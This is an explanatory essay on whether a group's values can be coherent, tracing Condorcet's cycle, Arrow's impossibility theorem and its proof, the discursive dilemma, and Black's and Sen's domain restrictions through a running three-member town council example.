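# Whether a group's values can be coherent, in theory and in practice

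## What would it mean for a group's values to be coherent?

A person's values are coherent, roughly, if they fit together well enough to guide a choice. Whether the values of a committee, an electorate or a whole society can be coherent is an old question in social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as the study of collective decision procedures. The field began in earnest in eighteenth-century France, and one of its first results was that a group's values can be incoherent even when each member's values are coherent.

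### Condorcet's cycle

For example, three members of a town council, Lena, Sam and Ella, might have to decide whether next year's budget should put liberty, security or equality first. Lena ranks liberty first, then security, then equality, or LSE for short. Sam's ranking is SEL and Ella's is ELS. Each member has a clear favourite and can compare any two of the priorities without contradiction.

They vote on the priorities two at a time.

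| Pair | Lena (LSE) | Sam (SEL) | Ella (ELS) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty or security | liberty | security | liberty | liberty, 2–1 |
| Security or equality | security | security | equality | security, 2–1 |
| Equality or liberty | liberty | equality | equality | equality, 2–1 |

The council therefore prefers liberty to security, security to equality, and equality to liberty. Social choice theorists call this a cycle. Whichever priority the council picks, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative.

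This happens because a different pair of people forms the majority each time. Lena and Ella outvote Sam, then Lena and Sam outvote Ella, then Sam and Ella outvote Lena. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) makes the general point in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that several distinct majorities are likely to exist at once when a question has more than two options. Nobody has to make the council's three comparisons consistent with one another, as Lena does with her own.

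The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the discovery in 1785 in a long book on the probability of majority decisions. Janet Heine Barnett translates his first example, which has 60 voters and three candidates, in *The French Connection* (2020). A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Condorcet remarked that such a result "implies contradiction", but he still supported pairwise voting. He proposed accepting the comparisons with the largest majorities first and disregarding the weakest. In his example that means dropping A's win over B, which leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins. Lena, Sam and Ella can't use this remedy, because all three of their majorities are 2–1.

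Another reason the cycle troubled Condorcet less than it might trouble the council is that, as Barnett explains, he treated votes as evidence about which candidate really was best. A contradictory result was a sign that some voters had erred, and probability theory could help find the most likely truth. It is much less obvious that there is a fact about whether liberty outranks equality, for which the three votes could be imperfect evidence.

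### The vocabulary

Lena's ranking is a *preference ordering*, which is a complete and transitive ranking of options from better to worse, with ties allowed. A ranking is *complete* if it compares every pair of options, and *transitive* if, whenever it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The council's majority preference is complete but not transitive, so it isn't a preference ordering.

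A *profile* is a list of preference orderings, one for each member. The council's profile is LSE, SEL, ELS. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each admissible profile into a group ranking. Pairwise majority voting is one such rule, and "copy Lena's ranking" is another. The group ranking need not be a good one, so a rule can return a cycle. The *domain* of a rule is the set of profiles it must be able to handle.

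The size of the domain matters. Three options allow 13 preference orderings if ties count, so three people can present 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Without ties, there are six orderings and 216 profiles. Pairwise majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of the 216: the six ways of distributing LSE, SEL and ELS among three people, and the six ways of distributing the reverse orderings. If those 12 never came up, majority voting would always give this council a proper ordering.

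The share of possible profiles that lead to cycles rises from one in eighteen as the number of people and the number of options grow. But this share is a poor guide to how often cycles occur in real groups, because real people's preferences aren't spread evenly across the possibilities. Even small systematic departures from an even spread can make cycles much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of social choice theory.

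### Three things that go by the name of coherence

The council lacks *ordering coherence*. A group has it when its ranking of the options is complete and transitive, whether or not its members agree.

A small change in one member's priorities can give the council a coherent ranking. Suppose Ella still puts equality first but now ranks security above liberty (ESL). Security then beats liberty 2–1, security still beats equality 2–1, and equality beats liberty 2–1. The council's ranking is security, equality, liberty, with no circle, even though each of the three members has a different favourite. Condorcet gave a larger example, also with 60 voters. Candidate C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, and B beats A by 35 to 25, so the electorate ranks them C, B, A, although only 18 voters put C first.

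*Agreement* is a much stronger condition. It requires the members to hold the same values, or values that support the same choices. If Lena, Sam and Ella all held SEL, every pairwise vote would be unanimous, and the council would automatically have ordering coherence. But a group with ordering coherence may be nowhere near agreement. Ella's swap, for example, has brought the council no closer to it in any sense she would recognise, because she still wants equality first and still loses.

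The remaining sense, *judgement consistency*, means that the statements a group accepts do not contradict one another. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) give the case of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Suppose the budget can cover either the tax cut or the defence increase, but can cover both only if other spending falls. One member accepts the tax cut, the defence increase and the cuts elsewhere. Another accepts only the defence increase, and a third only the tax cut. Each member's budget adds up, but majorities accept the tax cut and the defence increase while rejecting the cuts needed to pay for both.

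According to List and Pettit, the party therefore faces a dilemma. It can follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its positions consistent and overrule the majority on some question.

Condorcet's cycle is also a failure of judgement consistency, if one reads the council's votes as judgements on statements such as "liberty ranks above security". Majorities accept that liberty ranks above security and that security ranks above equality, but a majority denies that liberty ranks above equality. If ranking is transitive, these judgements contradict one another. Judgement consistency is the wider idea because it also applies to judgements about taxes, defence and matters of fact that involve no ranking.

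Consistency does not guarantee agreement either. Miller describes five voters deciding three unrelated yes-or-no issues. The winning positions do not contradict one another, and each has a 3–2 majority, but no voter supports all three. People can also agree on a choice while holding conflicting beliefs. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning.

### Five claims

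"A group can be coherent" may mean any of the following.

1. Some aggregation rule yields a coherent ranking for this group, with the preferences that its members have now.
2. One aggregation rule does so for every possible group, whatever its members prefer.
3. The members would come to agree under some course of development, for instance if they learned more and thought for longer.
4. Actual people can bring that development about, starting from where they are.
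5. They may rightly do so.

Claims 1 to 3 belong to theory because they concern what could be true, or what would happen, whether or not anyone can make it happen. Claims 4 and 5 belong to practice.

Claim 1 is easy to satisfy on its own. The council could adopt Lena's ranking, or it could declare a three-way tie, which is complete and transitive because preference orderings allow ties. Lena's ranking is unfair to the other two and the tie gives no guidance, but both are coherent. So the interesting versions of the claim always add conditions on how the rule must treat the members.

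The conditions also make claim 2 difficult. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for three or more options can satisfy a short list of modest-looking conditions across every possible profile. Arrow held the people and the options fixed and let only the preferences vary, but if no rule works even then, it is hard to see how one could work for all groups.

In 1952 the economist Ian Little questioned whether a group should care about profiles other than its own. If people's tastes changed, he wrote, one would expect a new group ranking, but there is no reason to demand that it correspond to the old one in any particular way. Arrow considered many profiles because people choose a procedure before they know what everyone will turn out to prefer. His reasoning seems right for a constitution, and for any scheme that would act on the values people *would* have after long reflection,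 because nobody has seen that profile yet. For three councillors with their rankings already on the table and a single budget to pass, Little's argument looks better to me.

Claim 3 is about agreement, and no theorem on voting rules proves or disproves it. Condorcet put more hope in improving voters than voting rules. He wrote, in Barnett's translation, that the progress of reason would do more for the good of peoples than the forms of their constitutions.

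Suppose he was right, and ten years of study and argument would lead Lena, Sam and Ella all to accept SEL. It would not follow that anyone could get them to put in the ten years. Whether anyone could is a question for the theory of feasibility, the part of political philosophy about what people are able to bring about. Nor would it follow that Lena and Sam may make Ella take part if she refuses.

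### Why the order of votes matters

A council whose majority preferences form a cycle can still pass a budget. It might vote between two of three priorities, then between the winner and the third. But the result depends on which two it votes on first.

| First vote | Winner then meets | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all vote with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty or security | equality | equality | security |
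| Security or equality | liberty | liberty | equality |
| Equality or liberty | security | security | liberty |

If everyone votes sincerely, the priority that enters last always wins, even though nobody's values change from one row to the next. So if Lena draws up the agenda, she can make liberty win by holding it back until the second round.

The members might foresee this and vote differently. In the second row, Sam's sincere vote helps security beat equality, but security then loses to liberty, his last choice. If he votes for equality in the first round instead, equality wins that round and then beats liberty, so Sam gets his second choice. Voting with this kind of foresight changes the winner in every row, but the result still depends on the order, because the three agendas lead to three different results. Once Ella holds ESL, however, sincere voting selects security under all three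 agendas.

The party with the budget problem is in the same position if it insists that later decisions fit earlier ones. If it decides on taxes and defence first, it must then cut other spending against the wishes of its majority. If it first decides to protect other spending, it can still cut taxes, but it can't increase defence spending.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe a real case of agenda influence in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. A few hundred fleets were still possible, and members felt strongly about the choice. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision,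 though they could not yet say how wide that range was. An agenda can also influence a group whose preferences contain no cycle, for instance if members misjudge what is coming later, so the club's decision is better evidence that the order of votes matters than that cycles are common.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock question whether a group ought to have an ordering at all. In Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, they argue that only individuals choose, and that group decisions result from putting individual choices through agreed rules. They see no reason to expect order in the results, or to think order desirable even if it could be achieved. Arrow at first defended the requirement of an ordering as part of rational choice. After Buchanan criticised him for transferring a property of individuals to groups, Arrow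 argued instead that transitivity makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to it. Plott later developed this idea and found that path independence doesn't require full transitivity. It is enough for strict preference to be transitive, even if indifference is not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem explains. The council's strict preferences are not transitive, so it doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

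Arrow's second defence seems to me-free of the fault that Buchanan found in the first.

The objection to path dependence doesn't assume a group mind, because the people it harms are Lena, Sam and Ella, who each have a stake in who writes the agenda. Buchanan and Tullock could answer that the three might agree on a fair way to set the agenda, such as drawing lots, and then accept the result. That may well be good enough for settling a dispute. But it doesn't help someone who wants to carry out the council's wishes, because the three rankings don't single out any priority as the one the council wants, and a lottery would only pick one without showing that the council wants it.

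## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A lottery can't show what the council wants, and pairwise majority voting returns only a cycle. But there are 13 to the power of 2,197 aggregation rules that never return a cycle, since a rule may assign any of the 13 orderings to each of the council's 2,197 profiles. Condorcet and the writers who followed him studied aggregation rules one at a time. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead listed properties that an acceptable rule should have and asked which rules have all of them. His answer, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), was that no rule does.

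### Arrow's five conditions

xRᵢy means that person i ranks x at least as high as y, and xPᵢy means that person i ranks x strictly above y. R and P without a subscript stand for the group's ranking, which the rule F derives from the profile. Arrow restated his conditions in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the form that has since become standard.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
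|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles every possible profile. | The domain of F contains every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of preference orderings |
| Social ordering | The group's ranking is always complete and transitive. | For all x, y, z: xRy or yRx; and if xRy and yRz, then xRz |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group. | If xPᵢy for every i, then xPy |
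| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no i such that, in every profile and for all x and y, xPᵢy implies xPy |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends on the members' preferences only through how they rank those two. | If, for every i, xRᵢy ⇔ xR′ᵢy and yRᵢx ⇔ yR′ᵢx, then xRy ⇔ xR′y |

In the last row, R′ᵢ and R′ are the rankings in a second profile.

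Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen calls these assumptions about numbers "not perhaps the most unrealistic of assumptions that economists have ever made".

Any four of the conditions are compatible. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering. Copying Lena's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. A rule that always declares a three-way tie fails only weak Pareto, because it declares a tie even when all three members hold SEL. The Borda count, a points system, fails only independence. If the council's rankings were certain to form one of the 204 profiles with neither individual ties nor a majority cycle, majority voting would fail only unrestricted domain.

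Arrow described the conditions as value judgements, so a person can reject one without making a mistake in logic.

### How the proof works

The economist Susumu Cato observes that most proofs take the same two steps. Sen's version is one of the best known, and in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, Gammie has written it out so that a computer can check it.

The proof uses sets of people who can together settle how the group ranks two options. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Goldman, 1998) gives Sen's two definitions of this power. A set of people is *decisive* for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever all members of the set do, whatever anyone else prefers. It is *almost decisive* if the group ranks x above y whenever all members of the set do and everyone else ranks y above x. Being almost decisive seems weaker, because it covers only the case where everyone outside the set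 is opposed.

Under Arrow's conditions, however, a group with even this weaker power over one pair has full power over every pair. Suppose Lena and Sam are almost decisive for security over equality, and both rank security first, equality second and liberty third. Ella ranks equality first and can rank the other two in either order.

1. The group ranks security above equality, because Lena and Sam do and Ella is opposed.
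2. It ranks equality above liberty, because all three members do (weak Pareto).
3. It therefore ranks security above liberty (transitivity).
4. Its ranking of security and liberty can't depend on where anyone puts equality (independence). So it ranks security above liberty whenever Lena and Sam do, whatever Ella thinks.

Lena and Sam are now decisive for security over liberty. A similar profile, in which both rank liberty first, shows that they are also decisive for liberty over equality. Repeating these two steps shows that they are decisive for every pair.

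The other step is to show that a decisive set of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive set. Suppose Lena and Sam are decisive, and that the council has its original profile, with LSE for Lena, SEL for Sam and ELS for Ella. Lena and Sam both rank security above equality, so the group does too. Because the group's ranking is complete, there are two possibilities for how it ranks liberty and equality.

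- **Liberty above equality.** Lena is the only member who ranks them that way. By independence, she must prevail on this pair whenever the other two oppose her, so she is almost decisive for it. By the first step she is then decisive for every pair.
- **Equality at least as high as liberty.** Since security is above equality, security must also be above liberty. Sam is the only member who agrees with that, so by the same reasoning Sam is decisive for every pair.

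Either way, one of them is a dictator.

The argument works for a decisive set of any size. If we split the set in two and give one part Lena's ranking, the other part Sam's, and everyone outside the set Ella's, one of the two parts must be decisive. By weak Pareto, the group as a whole is decisive, so repeatedly splitting it and keeping the decisive part eventually leaves a single decisive person.

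The proof requires a finite number of people, because with infinitely many the splitting need never end at one person. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) explains Fishburn's possibility theorem, which shows that some rule does satisfy unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, but only when the group is infinite.

The second step relies mainly on Condorcet's profile, so other voting rules share the problem with majority voting. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states the theorem this way: any rule that meets the other four conditions must produce a cycle for at least one profile, though some of the links in the cycle may be ties.

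### One rule for every profile

Arrow proved that no single rule meets all his conditions for every profile of individual rankings. He did not prove that some profile has no coherent group ranking, and every profile does have one. The Borda count always gives a complete and transitive ranking that respects unanimity and treats the members alike.

Arrow wrote in 1950 that the paradox of majority voting "need not occur", though some patterns of preference would produce it. His theorem extends this point to every rule of the relevant kind by showing that each one fails for some pattern of preferences.

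Popular accounts often claim more than Arrow's theorem proves. A 2010 Econlib blog post quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who takes Arrow to have shown that no preferences lie behind a group's choices, "not even in theory". But if Lena, Sam and Ella all came to hold SEL, the group would clearly have an underlying preference. Tabarrok's claim is plausible for some profiles, such as the council's original one, but it needs an argument about those profiles.

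Arrow's theorem still applies to anyone who must commit to a rule before seeing the profile, even though many of the 2,197 profiles are far-fetched. The proof requires only that people can rank some set of three options in any way. Arrow thought the problem was very likely to arise even if everyone cared only about their own consumption, leisure and saving.

### The Borda count and the price of independence

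Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option points for its place on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. The group then ranks the options by their totals. This ranking can't contain a cycle, because if A has at least as many points as B, and B has at least as many as C, then A has at least as many as C.

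In the council's original profile, each priority is ranked first once, second once and third once, so the Borda count gives each six points. The resulting ranking is coherent, but it is again a three-way tie.

Now suppose Ella moves liberty from second place to first, so that her ranking is LES. Lena and Ella still prefer liberty to security, and Sam still prefers security to liberty. But liberty now has seven points and security has six, so they are no longer tied. Independence forbids the group's ranking of liberty and security from changing just because Ella now ranks equality below liberty.

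With four options the order can reverse completely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks the candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B's total falls to 9 and A wins, although all three voters still rank A and B in the same order. The example also shows how a voter could gain by misreporting, an objection Borda reportedly answered by saying that he had intended his scheme for honest people.

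Arrow's argument against breaking independence supports a different principle. He argued that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. This is reasonable, but a candidate's death changes the list of options and can leave everyone's preferences as they were. Independence concerns changes in preferences when the options are fixed.

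In 1963 Arrow added that society can't observe preferences about options it can't choose. The encyclopedia reports a good reply from the political theorist Gerry Mackie. In the American presidential election of 2000, the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not have depended on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and their views of him were as observable as their views of anyone else.

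The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects that independence excludes information about fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket, so checking for envy requires knowing how each of them ranks the present division against a swap. Now suppose the only proposal is to take an apple and an orange from Bob and give them to Ann. Ann will be for it and Bob against it, whether or not the present division is free of envy. A rule that satisfies independence therefore can't favour the present division for being free of envy, since that depends on how Ann and Bob rank a third option, the swap.

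The mathematician Donald Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, goes further and traces the whole impossibility to this loss of information. A rule that takes each pair of options separately can't use the fact that the members' own rankings are transitive. The council's three 2–1 votes, for example, could also have come from three people with circular preferences: two who each prefer liberty to security, security to equality and equality to liberty, and one who has the opposite preferences. Someone who saw only the tallies couldn't tell this group from Lena, Sam and Ella, so it is less surprising that such a rule doesn't always produce a coherent group ranking.

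Saari's argument makes independence look like the weakest of the five conditions, at least as a requirement of reason. But dropping it allows bad rules as well as good ones. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, also violates independence. If 34% of voters rank the options xyz, 33% yzx and 33% zyx, plurality voting puts x first although 66% of voters put it last. Pairwise majority voting would rank y first. Someone who drops independence still has to choose among many conflicting rules, and Arrow's other conditions don't determine which one.

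### What if only one profile matters?

Little objected in 1952 that when a group's tastes change, its new ranking needn't correspond to its old one. This is in effect an objection to independence, the condition that ties the group's ranking in one profile to its ranking in another.

The complaint encouraged defenders of an older approach. Before Arrow, the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had worked with a social ordering for the preferences people actually have. Samuelson later insisted that "one and only one" pattern of individual orderings is needed. Sen pointed out in 1977 that Samuelson also allowed this to be any pattern. On Sen's interpretation, Samuelson accepted an unrestricted domain and rejected only the requirement that social rankings for different patterns be connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Arrow's theorem applies on neither interpretation,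 because allowing only one pattern restricts the domain, and allowing many without connecting their rankings drops the independence condition.

Non-dictatorship also means something different when there is only one profile. When Ella switched to ESL, majority voting ranked security first, equality second and liberty third, which is Sam's ranking. If this is the only profile, Sam counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense because the group agrees with him on every pair, even though he was just on the winning side of three fair votes. The economist Aanund Hylland made this point in 1986 and added that there is nothing necessarily wrong with such a result.

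In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, tried to close the gap that Samuelson had left by proving versions of Arrow's theorem that apply within a single profile. They replaced independence with a condition called *neutrality*, which requires that if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the group must do so too.

The council's original profile shows how strong this idea is, if we also assume that it shouldn't matter which members are on which side. Each of the three majorities is 2–1, so the group must treat all three comparisons alike. It can follow all the majorities, reverse them all, or declare three ties. Following or reversing them all gives a cycle, so only the ties are coherent. Even with a single known profile, the council still cannot coherently rank any option above another.

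Samuelson responded by rejecting neutrality. Suppose one proposal would move money from a rich Peter to a poor Paul, and another would move money from a poor Peter to a rich Paul. Paul favours both and Peter opposes both, so a neutral rule must approve both transfers or neither. Samuelson wrote of a similar case that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

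That is a convincing objection to neutrality when the group is ranking states of society, since it obviously matters who is poor. Without neutrality, the council could break its tie by asking, say, which of the three priorities the town has neglected most. But somebody has to decide that neglect is what matters. If Lena, Sam and Ella disagree about that too, the council's ranking is coherent only because it came from outside its members' rankings. The single-profile theorems leave coherence possible, but they make it hard to see how the pattern of preferences alone could produce it.

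### Asking for less than an ordering

Another response is to relax the requirement of a full ordering, for example by requiring strict preference, but not indifference, to be transitive. Plott found that this weaker requirement is enough for path independence.

Sen described a rule of this kind in 1969. The group ranks one option above another if every member does, and otherwise treats the two as tied. Suppose Lena holds LSE while Sam and Ella both hold SEL. All three prefer security to equality, so the group does too. But they disagree about where liberty ranks, so the group treats it as tied with both security and equality. This isn't an ordering, because in an ordering two options tied with liberty would also be tied with each other. Still, the group's strict preferences never run in a circle under this rule.

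This rule meets the rest of Arrow's conditions, but it gives every member a veto. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any rule that satisfies the weakened requirement and the rest of Arrow's conditions is an *oligarchy*. In an oligarchy, the group always adopts a strict preference shared by everyone in a fixed set of people (a single person, in a dictatorship), and each of them can block any strict preference that goes against their own.

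*Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* (Piggins 2017) shows how this result fits the proof of Arrow's theorem. The step that spreads power from one pair to all pairs needs only transitive strict preference, so it still holds. The step that shrinks the decisive set needs full transitivity. In the council's case, the argument that made Sam a dictator began with the possibility that equality and liberty were tied. If ties needn't be transitive, we can't infer anything about security and liberty from that tie, and the set of Lena and Sam may not shrink further.

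An oligarchy is a poor way for a group to get guidance. If it includes everyone, its members will rarely agree enough to rank one option above another. If it is small, it will reach more decisions, but only by ignoring the people outside it.

If people have rights, a group may be unable to meet even the bare requirement that its ranking contain no cycles. In Sen's 1970 example, two men called Lewd and Prude have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. If each man may decide about his own reading, the group must rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by weak Pareto the group must too, and its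 ranking is a cycle.

Sen proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain can avoid such cycles while respecting both unanimity and a minimal right of this kind for at least two people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, several critics deny that a right is the power to fix society's ranking of two states. They have a point, since Lewd's right to read a book doesn't obviously include a right to have society *prefer* that he read it. Still, the example shows that even a group of two can be incoherent because its members care about each other's private choices.

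### The discursive dilemma

The theorems so far concern rankings. Others concern the consistency of judgements, and they grew out of a problem like the one facing the party with the tax cuts. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986 using the example of a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable for breach of contract if and only if the defendant had an obligation not to do something and did it anyway.

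| | Was there an obligation? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict the law. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise wherever statements are logically connected, even without a legal doctrine.

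List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't make the problem go away. They asked for a rule with four properties:

- It handles every profile of consistent and complete judgements.
- It always returns consistent and complete judgements for the group.
- It treats all members alike (*anonymity*).
- It treats all statements alike, so that the group's view of any statement depends only on the members' views of that statement, and in the same way for each (*systematicity*).

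No such rule exists if the group must judge two independent statements and their combination, such as "there was an obligation and the defendant did it".

The table above is enough to prove it for three judges. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the court accepts a statement depends only on how many judges support it. If two supporters are enough, the court must accept that there was an obligation, that the defendant did it and that the defendant is not liable, which is inconsistent. If two are not enough, the court can't accept that there was an obligation, so to be complete it must accept that there was none. Only Judge 2 believes that, so one supporter must be enough. But then the court must also find the defendant liable, because Judge 1 thinks so, and nobody can be liable without an obligation.

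Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees strengthened the result in 2006 by showing that it still holds if one replaces anonymity with the weaker condition that there is no dictator. Franz Dietrich and List in 2007, and Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman in 2010, proved a more general theorem. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is a special case of it, since a ranking can be read as a set of judgements.

Majority voting on separate statements can produce a contradiction if, and only if, the statements and their denials include a set of three or more that is inconsistent as a whole but consistent if any one is removed. This can't happen when a group decides only unrelated questions, but it can when the group tries to work out what its values imply, because implications link the statements.

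One solution is the *premise-based procedure*. The judges vote on whether there was an obligation and on whether the defendant committed the alleged act, and the court derives its verdict from those two answers. The court finds the defendant liable, and its judgements are consistent and supported by reasons. But two of the three judges reject that verdict. Judge 2 could also prevent it by pretending to doubt that the defendant committed the act, so the procedure can reward dishonest voting.

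Another weakness of the procedure is that someone has to decide which statements are the premises, and this matters more for values than for contracts. If the court voted on obligation and liability instead, it would accept the obligation, deny liability and conclude that the defendant did not do the act in question, although two judges think otherwise. In a court, legal doctrine settles which questions come first, but there is often no such doctrine when people disagree about values. Some people reason from principles to cases, while others give up a principle when they dislike what it implies, and a premise-based procedure favors the first group.

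The court could also vote on liability alone and leave its reasons open, or accept only statements with more than two-thirds support. The stricter threshold would guarantee consistency in this case. But with three judges it requires unanimity, and these judges don't all agree on any of the three questions, so the court would have no view on any of them.

### Riker's reading and Sen's

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem proves that populist democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is impossible. Such a government requires the people to have a coherent will.

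Sen takes it to show how little information rankings contain. In his Nobel lecture, he recalls that utilitarian economists used to compare one person's gains with another's losses. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that such comparisons have no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. Economists who accepted this were left with each person's separate ranking, about as much information as a ballot gives. Arrow, who agreed that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning, built the restriction into his framework. The profile LSE, SEL, ELS is therefore the same whether Sam's life depends on security or he only slightly prefers it.

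Sen also gives a reason not to be too gloomy about impossibility theorems. If several rules meet a list of conditions, choosing between them means adding conditions until only one rule remains. One more condition may then leave none, so an impossibility can lie very close to the best possible result. For example, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for deciding between two options that handles all profiles, treats people alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to changes in the vote. May's theorem counts as an argument for majority rule, but adding any condition that majority rule fails would turn it into an impossibility theorem.

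Riker's conclusion is too strong if he means that no group has a coherent will. That would require a claim about every profile, and Arrow's theorem supports only a claim about every rule. The theorem also doesn't show how often real electorates have the profiles that cause trouble. Riker's conclusion is better supported in the cases where they do. When plurality voting elects x and pairwise voting elects y from the same ballots, calling either result *the* will of the people is misleading, because it implies that this will existed before anyone chose the rule.

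Sen's diagnosis is the better explanation of the theorem, but it helps some groups more than others. A planner ranking policies can investigate how badly each would affect people. Officials counting votes usually have only the ballots, and they can't easily ask how strongly voters feel, because voters who expect strong feelings to count have a reason to claim them. For the council, much depends on what the members have told each other. If they have shared only their rankings, and these are LSE, SEL and ELS, Riker is right that there is no popular will to find. If Ella's ranking changed to ESL, he would be wrong, because a majority would then prefer security to each alternative.

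## How much must people agree, and does discussion get them there?

Ella's switch from ELS to ESL gives the council a coherent ranking even though its three members still have three different favourites. The economist Duncan Black worked out in 1948 why such a small change can be enough.

### Black's theorem

We can place the priorities on a line, with liberty on the left, security in the middle and equality on the right. Lena's favourite is liberty, Sam's is security and Ella's is equality. Since Ella's switch, all three like the other priorities less the further they are from their favourite in either direction.

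A profile is *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on a line like this so that each member likes them less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. Ella's original ranking, ELS, doesn't fit, because her liking drops at security and rises again at liberty. No other order works for the original profile either, because anyone who ranks the middle option last has a dip there, and every option is somebody's last choice.

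Black proved that if a profile is single-peaked and the number of members is odd, pairwise majority voting gives a coherent ranking. The median member's favourite ranks first, where the median member is the one in the middle when the members line up by their favourites.

Suppose a council of five is setting a local tax, and the members' favourite rates are 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 9%. The median member wants 4%. If someone proposes 5% instead, the members who want 1%, 2% and 4% vote against it, because 5% is further than 4% from the rates they want. If someone proposes 2%, the members who want 4%, 5% and 9% vote against it. Any other rate is above or below 4%, and the median member forms a majority with the members on the opposite side.

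The rest of the ranking is coherent for the same reason. The members' preferences among any three tax rates are still single-peaked along the same line, so one of the three beats the other two, which can't happen in a cycle.

Single-peaked preferences also remove the incentive to vote strategically, as Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. The member who wants 1% can move the median only by pretending to want more than 4%, which would raise the tax. With such preferences, majority voting in the council meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

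With an even number of members, ties can make the group's ranking incoherent even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose Lena is away, Sam holds SLE and Ella holds ESL. Equality then ties with both security and liberty. If ties were transitive, security and liberty would tie too, but both members prefer security. Moulin's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is to add a *phantom voter*, an imaginary member with a fixed ranking that fits the same line. This makes the group's ranking coherent, though somebody has to choose the phantom's preferences.

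### Sen's weaker condition

Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that even less structure will do. His condition is easiest to understand by asking what a cycle requires.

Suppose one majority of a group prefers liberty to security and another prefers security to equality. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so somebody must rank liberty first, security second and equality third. If a third majority prefers equality to liberty, the majority preferences form a cycle. By the same reasoning, somebody must then rank security first, equality second and liberty third, and somebody else must rank equality first, liberty second and security third. The cycle therefore requires all three rankings, so each value is ranked first, second and third by different people.

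Sen's condition, *value restriction*, rules this out. It requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks in the middle, or nobody ranks last. Single-peaked profiles meet it because nobody ranks the middle option last. The condition also holds if people are choosing where along a road to put a rubbish dump and everyone wants it as far from home as possible, because nobody ranks the middle site first.

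Deep disagreement about one option can prevent majority cycles. Suppose some people in a town rank security first (SLE or SEL) and the rest rank it last (LES or ELS). If all four rankings occur, each priority is somebody's last choice, so the town's profile isn't single-peaked. But its majority preferences can't form a cycle, because nobody ranks security in the middle.

Three people ranking three options without ties can produce 216 profiles. Of these, 168 are single-peaked, 36 are not single-peaked but still meet Sen's condition, value restriction, and 12 produce majority cycles. Large groups violate value restriction more easily, because three people with the wrong rankings are enough, but a violation doesn't always produce a cycle. For example, if three members of a council of five rank the options LSE, majority voting returns LSE whatever the other two think.

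### Agreeing what the dispute is about

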